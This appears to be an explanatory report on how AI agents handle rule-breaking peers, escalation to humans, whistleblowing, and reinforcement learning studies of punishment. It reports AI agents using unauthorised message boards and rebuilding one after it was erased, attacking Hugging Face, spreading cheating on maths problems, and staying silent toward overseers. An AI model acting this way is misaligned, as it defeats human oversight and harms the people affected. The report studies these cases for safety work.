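Even if a check caught 95% of false reports, A could still gain by filing one every morning unless false reports had consequences. Removing E would give A another 5 calls a minute, or 2,400 over an eight-hour day. With a 5% chance of passing the check, a false report would gain A 120 calls a day on average, while writing it might use 10.

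The operator could remove most of this temptation by keeping E's 20 calls in reserve instead of dividing them among the agents that reported it. This wastes some capacity unless the operator offers the calls to a sixth owner who had no part in the dispute. Rival advertisers are harder to deal with because nobody can stop the remaining sellers from attracting a removed seller's customers.

The penalty should also depend on how good the evidence is. All five of Ye and Steinhardt's rules use permanent removal. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future work could test slower service or temporary suspension, which would do less harm to wrongly accused agents but might be weaker deterrents. On the search service, E would lose 100 calls from a wrongful ten-minute cap and 9,600 calls in the first eight-hour day of a wrongful removal.

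## When should an agent bring in a human?

The operator can leave most overruns to a program that counts calls, but someone has to decide the cases its rules don't cover. An agent can escalate such a case, as D did when it sent the traffic log to its owner and let the owner decide.

There are four arguments for escalating to a human: an agent has little authority to discipline somebody else's agent, its evidence is often doubtful, some sanctions can't be undone, and owners can settle conflicts that their agents can't. All four are true much of the time, but they don't justify sending every case to a person.

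### What a person can add

Agents need a human mainly for responses that nobody has approved beforehand. A's owner deployed it to search, so A may stop swapping results with E or send it a warning, but it has no authority to negotiate a new quota. Waiting for someone who does gives E time to take more calls. If E overruns every minute and A's owner reads the message eight hours later, E will have taken 9,600 calls from the other four. Owners can avoid such delays by granting authority in advance. Under the ladder of sanctions, the operator caps E after a third overrun without asking anyone, because all five owners agreed to that step.

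Doubtful evidence is a reason to ask a person only if that person knows something the agent doesn't. If A forwards its log to its owner, and the owner has no other information, the owner's guess will be no better than A's. But E's owner knows whether it installed a new version last night, and the operator knows whether it ordered a load test. A should ask whoever is likely to have the missing fact.

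Whether a sanction can be undone matters more. Suppose E has overrun twice in a row. In the earlier example with independent errors, this means it has a 92% chance of being a defector. A person will review the case and decide it correctly, but this will take time. Meanwhile, a defector would overrun in half of all minutes. The table shows the expected number of calls E would lose if innocent, or the others would lose if E is a defector.

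| Response | Person decides after 1 hour | Person decides after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Remove E for an eight-hour day, with no review | 768 | 768 |
| Let E carry on until the person decides | 552 | 2,208 |
| Cap E at 10 calls a minute until the person decides | 48 | 192 |

Waiting four hours with no cap does more damage than a removal that might be wrong. The cap does far less damage than either, because it stops the overruns and takes little from an innocent agent. If E were deleting shared files, the equivalent would be to suspend its permission to delete and let a person decide everything else. Because a step like this limits the damage during the wait, delay is a weak reason not to ask a person.

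The owners can also do things that no agent can, such as changing the quota, paying compensation or deciding that E's work really is more urgent this week. When the three Claude agents with conflicting instructions settled their dispute by holding a tournament, two users lost the work they had asked for. If the agents had asked, the users might have found a solution that suited all three, such as giving each agent its own copy of the program. This reasoning fails when the owners benefit from the harm, as they do under the sellers' price floor.

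### When most alarms are false

A person can consider one case carefully, but a large platform may produce hundreds a day. Suppose agents interact 10,000 times a day and 1% of these interactions involve a violation. The agents report 90% of the violations, but also mistakenly report 5% of the innocent interactions.

Of the 100 violations, the agents report 90. Of the 9,900 innocent interactions, they report 495. The share of alerts that are real is:

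90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the 585 alerts take about 49 hours, a full day's work for six people. Reviewers who find that 85% of alerts are false may also start to dismiss them unread, which would make the agents' reports useless.

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 90 | 495 | 15% | 49 |
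| Agents report every violation | 100 | 495 | 17% | 50 |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 16 |
| A second, independent check with the original rates | 81 | 25 | 77% | 9 |

Better detection of violations hardly reduces the workload, because nearly all of it comes from innocent interactions that are flagged by mistake. A second check reduces it a great deal, although it raises the number of missed violations from 10 to 19. But if the second checker runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes, it will confirm every false alarm. Anderson recommends that monitors always use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

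Asking the other agent first could also cut false alarms. If checking E's answer against the log cleared up four out of five, 99 would remain, as in the third row. Merging repeated alerts would help too, since a single faulty retry loop can produce hundreds in a morning. Most violations can wait for a daily summary. An agent should interrupt a person only if the person's answer could still change the outcome, for example when E is about to do something irreversible.

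### Four possible recipients

A can most easily justify telling its own owner. A works for this owner and is losing its calls, so telling the owner breaks no confidence. The owner can decide whether the dispute is worth pursuing and stop A from taking it further than the loss warrants.

The operator can check the service's own count and cap E within a minute. It needs to know which agent overran, when and by how much, but not what A searched for, which might show a rival what A's owner is working on. The owners could write into their agreement which facts an agent may report, so that agents don't have to guess what is confidential. The operator also has to guard against false reports from agents that would gain from E's removal.

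E's owner can repair the retry loop or withdraw a bad instruction. But A may not know who owns E, and a direct complaint would commit A's owner to an accusation it hasn't approved. A can avoid both problems by asking the operator to pass a message to E's owner. The message achieves little if E is doing what its owner wants.

Regulators, the police and journalists have no interest in a search quota. An agent can't take back what it tells them, and a false accusation could ruin a business or lead to an arrest. Contacting them therefore requires a much better reason than the other three messages do, such as serious harm to people outside the group that nobody in the group will stop.

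### When the owner is the offender

The sellers' price floor might be such a reason, because a seller's agent that reports the cartel only to its owner may be reporting it to the person responsible.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that agents should be able to disclose wrongdoing in cases like this, but only through a procedure set up beforehand. They start from the usual understanding of human whistleblowing, in which someone with privileged access to an organisation's information breaks a duty of secrecy to inform an outsider who may be able to put things right. A's report about the quota would not qualify as whistleblowing, since A has no duty to keep E's traffic secret.

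An agent might disclose something about the organisation that made or deployed it, about its user, or about another agent. Slavkovik and colleagues treat disclosure about a user as a question of when confidentiality has exceptions, as between doctor and patient. They favour very strong privacy at home, and give the example of a smart house that calls the police because it detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. They find disclosure about other agents the hardest to argue for, because it isn't clear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. Their detailed procedure covers only disclosure about the organisation, partly to avoid what they call "random snitching".

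The procedure has four parts: monitoring for breaches, authorised channels for reporting them, verification, and protection against retaliation and abuse. An agent would normally report to the organisation's own compliance staff. If they fail to act, or if the case is urgent, the report can go to an independent auditor or a regulator, which in the cartel case would be a competition authority.

The people who receive a report check that the agent had legitimate access to the information, that the report alleges real wrongdoing, and that the claim is coherent and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A breach of secrecy that fails these checks counts as an unauthorised disclosure. After the checks, the recipients replace the agent's name with a pseudonym. Only designated investigators can look up the real identity, and the system logs each lookup.

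Companies have several reasons not to build agents that report breaches. Developing them would cost money, and the reports would reduce the advantage companies get from knowing more than their users. An attacker could also exploit the reporting channel to extract secrets. The law is unsettled too. A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches, but Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it also protects a developer who builds an agent that reports them, and who would be liable if the agent was wrong.

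The proposal is an argument with a formal sketch, and nobody has tested it on working agents. It depends on someone being able to tell whether a case is urgent and whether a claim fits the evidence, and these are the judgments an agent is most likely to get wrong. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, because designers don't yet build machines to recognise that their own operation might be illegal.

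### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both have been more restrictive about outside disclosure. In the January 2026 version of its document, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to report rogue behaviour by any AI, including itself, to its principals, even if they haven't asked. If the agents around Claude drift towards something harmful or deceptive, Claude should refuse to go along and should bring in a human where it can. Anthropic also advises Claude that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

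Anthropic accepts in the same document that an AI could in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders once it has tried everything else. For now, though, it wants Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because it thinks Claude's judgement is not good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has made no arrangements for such reports.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec list whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals that a model must not take up on its own initiative. This doesn't prevent a model from telling its own user what another agent has done. Both companies periodically revise their documents, so owners should check the version that applies to the model they use.

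Under either document, A could tell its owner about E, but a seller's agent could not go to a competition authority on its own initiative. The overload example gives some support to this restriction, because at the original rates 85% of the accusations that reached the authority would be false, and each would concern a real business. But the restriction harms buyers whenever the owner is the offender, because an owner whose agent refuses to fix prices can replace it with one that will.

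### Agents that refuse but don't report

In 2025, people worried that models might report people too readily. The software developer Willison, in *t3dotgg/SnitchBench*, recalls that Anthropic's documentation showed Claude 4 might contact the authorities about a user when its instructions told it to "take initiative" in enforcing its values and it found evidence of wrongdoing. Theo Browne then built a benchmark, SnitchBench, to test other models for the same behavior.

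More recent studies of agents working in groups have found too little reporting. Zarov and colleagues trained teams of agents on a shared reward. The teams kept refusing to join a cyberattack, but they reported it to human overseers less often as training went on. Reporting also declined in a scenario where agents could have taken control from humans, though none did. In a third scenario, at every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. Reporting fell there too, but later recovered.

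The agents still paid attention to one another's conduct. In their ordinary tasks, the share of runs that included a peer review rose from 40% to 67% during training. Zarov and colleagues describe the agents as increasingly insular and suspect this happened because training never rewarded reports to anyone outside the team, though their experiments did not test this. They plan to try rewarding such reports, which would also require penalizing false ones.

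In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. None tried to alert a human and very few considered it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators used an AI classifier to search about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and they warn that their AI tools made mistakes. They could have missed an isolated attempt, but are unlikely to have missed frequent ones.

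A single report might have been valuable. By OpenAI's account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 6 July, the company replaced the storage system behind one of these boards, which erased the messages, but Anderson notes that it did so without detecting the board. Two days later the agents had started a new one, and by 11 July about 700 of them were taking part in the attack. If an agent had reported the earlier board, OpenAI would have had time to look for the new one.

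Anderson's explanation for the silence is that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so few of them had a reason to object. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more deferential to their peers. But some agents did have doubts. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to keep away from them, but did not tell a human.

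Agents in a Google DeepMind study were much more willing to object. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 100 agents a series of mathematical problems. After one agent found a loophole, cheating spread through the group, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" 34 extremely hard problems. About a quarter of the agents resisted. They audited the false proofs, warned their peers, organised a boycott and filed complaints, until they outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14. When this wasn't enough, some of them used a tool for reporting software bugs to get humans' attention.

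Not all of these agents had come together because they were interested in cheating, which may be why more of them objected. They could also reach a human through the bug tool, though nobody had intended it for complaints. For the shared quota, the owners could set up such a channel deliberately and tell every agent when to use it.

### Hotlines for agents

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported on two new hotlines that let agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research and one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, created one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. It suits agents in restricted environments, which can often use the internet only to fetch web pages. The agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, where the hotline's server can read it. Greenblatt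 asks humans not to use the hotline. He publishes its encryption keys in more than one place so that senders can check that they match.

The other hotline is for agents with full internet access. According to Begeek, an agent can file a report with a one-line command, without a browser or an email address. Humans can file reports too, and the sender can make a report public.

A hotline that lets agents send warnings out of a restricted environment could also let them leak trade secrets. Agents had already used page requests to write messages on a German wiki in the DSE Wiki incident. An owner worried about leaks may therefore block the hotline along with everything else. The organisation behind a hotline also can't see the logs it would need to check a report, whereas the operator of the search service can look up E's calls in a minute. At the false-alarm rates in the overload example, the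 hotline's staff would spend most of their time on innocent agents they knew nothing about. A model that follows Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules would also probably need its principal's permission to contact a third party.

A hotline also helps only if agents will use it. Begeek quotes George Ingrebretsen of the AI Village project as saying that only about five or six of the thousands of agents in the Hugging Face incident had considered raising the alarm. Some agents had gained access to the internet by then, so the lack of a channel can't fully explain why they kept quiet. Owners would probably have to instruct or train their agents to report before a hotline made much difference.

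Companies could instead do the reporting themselves. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would disclose certain incidents involving their agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. This protects confidential information better than a hotline, because people decide what leaves the company. But a company may prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and it can't disclose incidents that its agents didn't report and its monitoring missed.

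Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, objects to training agents to watch one another. According to Begeek, he worries that this could teach them bad norms and lead to something like an automated surveillance state. He would rather show agents examples of good cooperation, such as friendly forums. His objection seems stronger against sending agents to look for wrongdoing than against letting them report what they come across. Agent A already reads the traffic log to plan its own calls, so it can report what E did there without reading E's messages or following E to other services.

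## What do reinforcement learning agents learn about punishing?

A's owner can tell A in writing how to respond to E. A developer can also let an agent learn a response by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The result is a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers train language models this way too, so the method can affect how A treats a defector even if nobody considered defectors during training.

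Learning is harder when several agents learn at once. Suppose all five agents start by making random numbers of calls and receive a reward for each finished task. In some minutes E makes 40 calls, finishes more tasks, and becomes a little more likely to make 40 again. The same happens to the other four. Soon they overload the service and everyone's reward falls, but an agent that cuts back alone loses even more. Each agent is an *independent learner*: it treats the others as part of its surroundings, like a slow network. It adapts to what they do, but its training doesn't account for how its own behavior affects what they learn.

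### Defection as a skill

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which agents move around a grid and need a long series of actions to cooperate or defect. To check that such a game is a dilemma, the researchers paired cooperative and defecting policies, let them play whole episodes, and entered the average rewards in a payoff table. A game is a *sequential social dilemma* if its table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or a closely related game.

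In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can hit its rival twice with a beam to remove the rival for a while and have the apples to itself. Firing the beam earns no direct reward, and it counts here as defection, not punishment. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. Independent learners therefore tend to defect when doing so soon brings them a reward and most of the harm falls on others.

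Agents also have to be able to learn how to punish. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fired at rivals more often, because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together, and larger networks made agents more cooperative because hunting together was the harder skill. So a designer can't assume that a more capable agent will defect either more or less.

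### The punisher pays now

If defection pays, agents might still learn to punish it. Suppose A can spend 1 call on a penalty that will save A, B, C and D 2 calls each, 100 steps later. Between them they gain 7 calls. But learning agents usually discount later rewards, and Leibo and colleagues used a common rate of 1% per step. A's own share is then worth:

2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.73 calls

This is less than the 1 call A spends, so A learns not to punish. Reinforcement learning researchers call the difficulty of connecting an action with a later reward *credit assignment*. Second-order free riding makes it worse because three-quarters of the benefit never shows up in A's reward. Even if A didn't discount the future, it would have to separate the effect of one penalty from everything else that happened in those 100 steps.

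Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Facebook and several universities tried different ways around this problem.

### Envy and guilt

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents an immediate reason to care about unequal results in two five-agent games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and a stripped patch never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from a river. In both games, an agent can punish another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other's by 50.

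The researchers changed each agent's reward using a formula from economics:

Adjusted reward = own reward − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

An agent's shortfall is how far each other agent is ahead of it, counting those behind as zero, and its lead is the reverse. The researchers compare α to envy and β to guilt, though both are just numbers in the training signal. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

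If we apply the formula to one minute of the quota, with calls as the reward, A has 15 calls, which is 25 fewer than E and the same as the other three. Its average shortfall is 25 / 4 = 6.25, so its adjusted reward is 15 − 5 × 6.25 = −16.25. Anything that takes calls from E raises A's adjusted reward at once, even if A gains no calls. E is 25 calls ahead of everyone, so its adjusted reward is 40 − 0.05 × 25 = 38.75, still far better than the 20 it would get by complying. Complying would be better for E only if the weight on guilt were above 0.8. In the games, agents compared running totals at every step, so the effect of a small weight could add up.

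A single envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing in Harvest, because it fined those who took too many. But the group lost a large share of its harvest to the fines, much as people did in many punishment experiments. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, perhaps because fines don't teach free riders how to clean the river. In groups of only guilty agents, though, two of the five regularly cleaned without anyone having to fine them. Other agents could easily exploit the guilty ones, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

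When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. This supports their explanation that the signal works by giving agents an earlier reason to act.

Envy is a poor substitute for a norm, though, because envious agents punish success whether or not it came from a breach. In another test, they pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing by it. An agent trained this way might attack E even if E's owner had paid for 40 calls. It would also need access to every other agent's rewards, which competing owners are unlikely to share, and a penalty that, like the fine, hurts the target severely but takes little from the punisher.

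### Keeping an account of the harm

Tit-for-tat punishes by withdrawing cooperation, so it needs no fine. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as cooperating.

Their agent first learns two policies by playing against itself. It learns the cooperative one from the sum of both players' rewards and the selfish one from its own reward alone. With a new partner, it starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner makes an unexpected move, the agent simulates the rest of the game with that move and with the expected one, and adds the partner's estimated gain to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly just long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained, then cooperates again. With the usual prisoner's dilemma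 payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner gains 2 from one defection and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so two rounds are enough.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins, a game where two players earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but if a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

| Strategy | Score against its own kind | Loss to a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
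|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Permanent retaliation | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only learned tit-for-tat made cooperation the partner's better choice. Permanent retaliation treated any unexpected move as a defection and never forgave it, so it behaved almost exactly like a constant defector. Two policies can reach the same good result in different ways, so judging a partner by results avoids mistaking an unexpected move for a defection. An agent that tracked debts by results would record none for E's harmless overruns at night.

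The researchers also trained new selfish agents against fixed partners in Coins. The new agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with a partner that used learned tit-for-tat, and both sides earned more.

Of the older methods, this one comes closest to something A could use, at least for swapping search results with E. But it covers only two players, so it doesn't suit the quota. The agent also has to simulate its partner's future rewards, which is easy in Coins but hard when the partner works for a company that A knows nothing about.

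### Paying others to cooperate

An agent can also change what its neighbours learn by rewarding them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can reward but not penalise one another. In one of its games, two agents are in a locked room. One must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through the door and gain 10. Neither agent has an incentive to pull the lever unless the other rewards it for doing so.

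Simply giving agents a "pay" action worked unreliably because of the credit assignment problem. Ordinary training improves an agent's reward within one episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later. Training therefore counts the reward the payer gives up but not the later benefit.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained the payments separately from the agent's other actions:

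1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, counting the payments as part of its reward.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payments according to its own reward in the second episode, minus what it paid in the first.

The agent that gives the reward calculates how giving slightly more would have changed the recipient's update, and how that would have changed the giver's own reward. With this method, the two agents' combined reward came close to the maximum of 10 − 1 = 9. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

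These agents learned to influence others without built-in envy or guilt, but only to increase their own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one agent paired with an ordinary learner rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected itself.

The method also depends on partners that learn from each reward and can't refuse it. A deployed language model's weights usually don't change until its developer trains it again. If B offered E 5 calls to respect the quota, E could respond only to the message or to its owner's instructions about such offers. If E were rewarded for stopping, other agents might start exceeding the quota to get the same offer.

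### Learning what the group punishes

The methods described so far need data on other agents' rewards or a model of how they learn. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, looked for a signal that agents with different owners could share more easily. In their simulations, every agent sees a public record of who had a chance to punish whom, what the situation looked like, and whether the punishment happened.

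Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts situations into those the group would punish and those it wouldn't. The agent receives a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts the group would, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it predicts the group wouldn't. The bonus arrives immediately, so the agent doesn't have to discover the later benefit to the group.

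In one game, 16 agents planted red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, so they did best by agreeing on either colour. Agents with the classifier usually settled on one dominant colour and earned more than ordinary learners, even after the losses from punishment. They punished at least as much, but they targeted free riders and agents that planted the wrong colour, while ordinary learners mostly fought over berries.

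Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify blue as approved, and the bonus reinforced that norm. This is an example of what Boyd and Richerson warned about punishment. An agent that learns only what its group punishes can't tell whether it is enforcing the quota or a price floor.

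In the experiment, agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. When the researchers let the classifier keep learning throughout training, the group's rewards rose and then fell. This may be because once everyone complies, the record no longer contains examples of the breach, so the classifier stops identifying it as punishable. Deleting old cases from a log could cause similar trouble for agents that learn the norm from it, so an operator who deletes them should at least keep the written rule.

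### Practice on a pointless rule

Agents may need practice before they can enforce even a useful rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020; later version 2022) found that a pointless second rule could supply that practice.

Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous kind, because too much happened between collecting it and the poison taking effect.

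In other runs, a rule forbade eating the poisonous berry, and any agent that ate it changed colour, a mark the others could see. An agent could give up 20 points to take 35 from another. If the target was marked, the punisher received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third set of runs, the rule also forbade eating a harmless berry, and agents that ate it were marked in the same way.

Agents trained with both rules spent less time poisoned than agents trained with the useful rule alone. Late in training they even ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although there were twice as many kinds to avoid. The extra rule helped because it gave agents more early violations on which to practise punishing. To punish, an agent must recognise the mark, approach and aim, and these skills are the same for both rules. With more practice, agents learned to punish reliably sooner, and agents learn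 to comply only once punishment is reliable. Some groups with only the useful rule, but none with both, later relapsed into punishing unmarked agents.

The pointless rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Every correct punishment still lowered that total by 20 points, and every mistaken one by 55.

The simulation rewarded agents for punishing, so none of them had a reason to leave it to others. Unlike the people in Alam and Rai's experiments, the agents couldn't profit from punishing the innocent, because the marks were always accurate and agents lost points for punishing an unmarked agent. A service that rewarded C for punishing E would need equally reliable marks.

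An earlier paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), gives a different argument for pointless rules: they let members see whether their group enforces its rules. It proves that if these rules impose no burden, groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs. For example, the five owners could require a job number on every call. Leaving it out would harm nobody, but the response would show whether anyone checks the log. The argument about practice is weaker for language models, since a developer can let them practise in a simulation without burdening a real service with rules that may be hard to abolish.

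### What carries over to language models

Language models drifted towards defection as the older agents had, despite having learned a great deal about human norms before being trained in games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games, and all the models ended up greedy in all three.

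In one game, two players divide hats, books and balls. Suppose, ignoring the balls, that there are 10 hats and 10 books. A hat is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the reverse is true of books. If the players together ask for more of an item than there is, the game divides it in proportion to their requests.

| What the players ask for | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
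| Each asks only for its favourite item | 100 | 100 |
| First asks for everything, second for its favourite | 105 | 50 |
| Both ask for everything | 55 | 55 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and ordinary training leads both players to ask for everything. The greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI that was too cooperative to protect itself. Nobody had trained the greedy models to be selfish. Each learned from its own reward, just as Zarov and colleagues' teams stopped reporting misconduct without being trained to keep quiet. Piche and colleagues mention a similar problem outside the laboratory, in which many crawlers collecting training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some down.

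Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a method earlier researchers had developed for small networks. Ordinary training reinforces actions that turned out better than expected for the agent. Advantage Alignment also reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The resulting models cooperated with cooperators and punished greedy players by asking for more themselves. When they stopped training one of these models and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner couldn't exploit it and moved towards cooperation, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's newcomers had.

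This is good evidence that a language model can learn to respond to defection without a special punishment action. The model needs data on its partner's rewards only during training, so A wouldn't need to see E's rewards once deployed. But the training partners were current and earlier versions of the same model, in two-player games. Real partners come from other developers and may defect in ways the model has never encountered. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) similarly trains one language model to influence another's learning, and updates the first only after the second has updated several times. Nothing like this happens in a dispute between two deployed agents whose models stay fixed.

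Vinitsky's idea of learning from sanctions is harder to apply to language models. A model can read a public record directly, but *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that sanctions often don't reveal which rule was broken, and finds that models have particular difficulty learning arbitrary rules from observation alone. *NormGym* (2026) examined what models believed about a norm after interacting with others. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 inferred, 43% were neither stated nor implied by the real norm, and many of these concerned zones that did not exist in the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred fewer rules, of which 34% were at least partly correct. An agent that enforced such beliefs would punish others for breaking rules it had made up. This is another reason for the operator to state the limit and the breach publicly when it sanctions E.

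Language models may leave out peer punishment when they design rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, but always ones for the simulation or an overseer to impose. They never suggested that an agent should accept a loss to punish another, although rules produced by an evolutionary search did include this. For the shared quota, the agents' preference seems sensible, since the operator can cap E's calls and A has no beam with which to punish E.

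## How do language-model agents treat defectors?

Most owners will choose a language model, write instructions and connect it to their tools, without ever training it to punish. If the instructions don't mention defectors, A's response to E's 40 calls will depend on habits the model picked up in training. Researchers have looked for these habits by putting models into games first designed for people, into simulated fisheries and into competing businesses.

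### Choosing to live under sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people could choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group whose members could sanction one another or one whose members could not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members.

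Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens a round, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. The agents could not talk, and the researchers shuffled their names every round, so none of them could build a reputation.

Deterring a free rider took few tokens in this game. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, a lone free rider keeps 20 tokens and loses 20 × 1.6 / 7 = 4.6 tokens of income from the project, for a net gain of 15.4. The other six can more than cancel that gain by spending one token each, which takes 18 tokens from the free rider.

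| Model | Pattern over 15 rounds | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | Over 99% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | Increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
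| o3-mini, medium effort | No change | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | No change | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Unstable | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | Unstable | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | Increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| People (2006 experiment) | – | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |

The last five models in the table are *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. None of them became more cooperative over time. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its stated reason in one case was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents in the cooperative groups were 63 percentage points more likely to justify a decision by the good of the group than agents in the defecting groups.

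People punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. Rewards do have the advantage of keeping tokens in the group, since each token spent goes to another member, whereas each punishment destroys four tokens. Even occasional punishment seems to have reduced earnings substantially. At its average contribution of 18.7 tokens, Llama should have earned 40 + 0.6 × 18.7 = 51.2 tokens a round, but it earned 46.8. GPT-4o, which never punished, earned 48.1 despite contributing less.

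The cooperative models also had little to punish, since none of their agents ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. We therefore can't learn from this experiment how a group of GPT-4o agents would treat a persistent free rider. Researchers would have to plant one in the group to find out.

The results for reasoning models may also be out of date. The researchers ran their tests between January and March 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of this game with newer models. They tested o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort only once each. Affonso found large changes in cooperation between model generations in the prisoner's dilemma, so o1-mini is a poor guide to how its successors behave.

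### Punishment that brings no cooperation

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated the punishment experiment that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students in 16 cities. Groups of four agents played ten rounds with the same payoffs and price of punishment. Teo used only Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Since the models come from one family, differences between them are more likely to reflect size than a developer's training methods.

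| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

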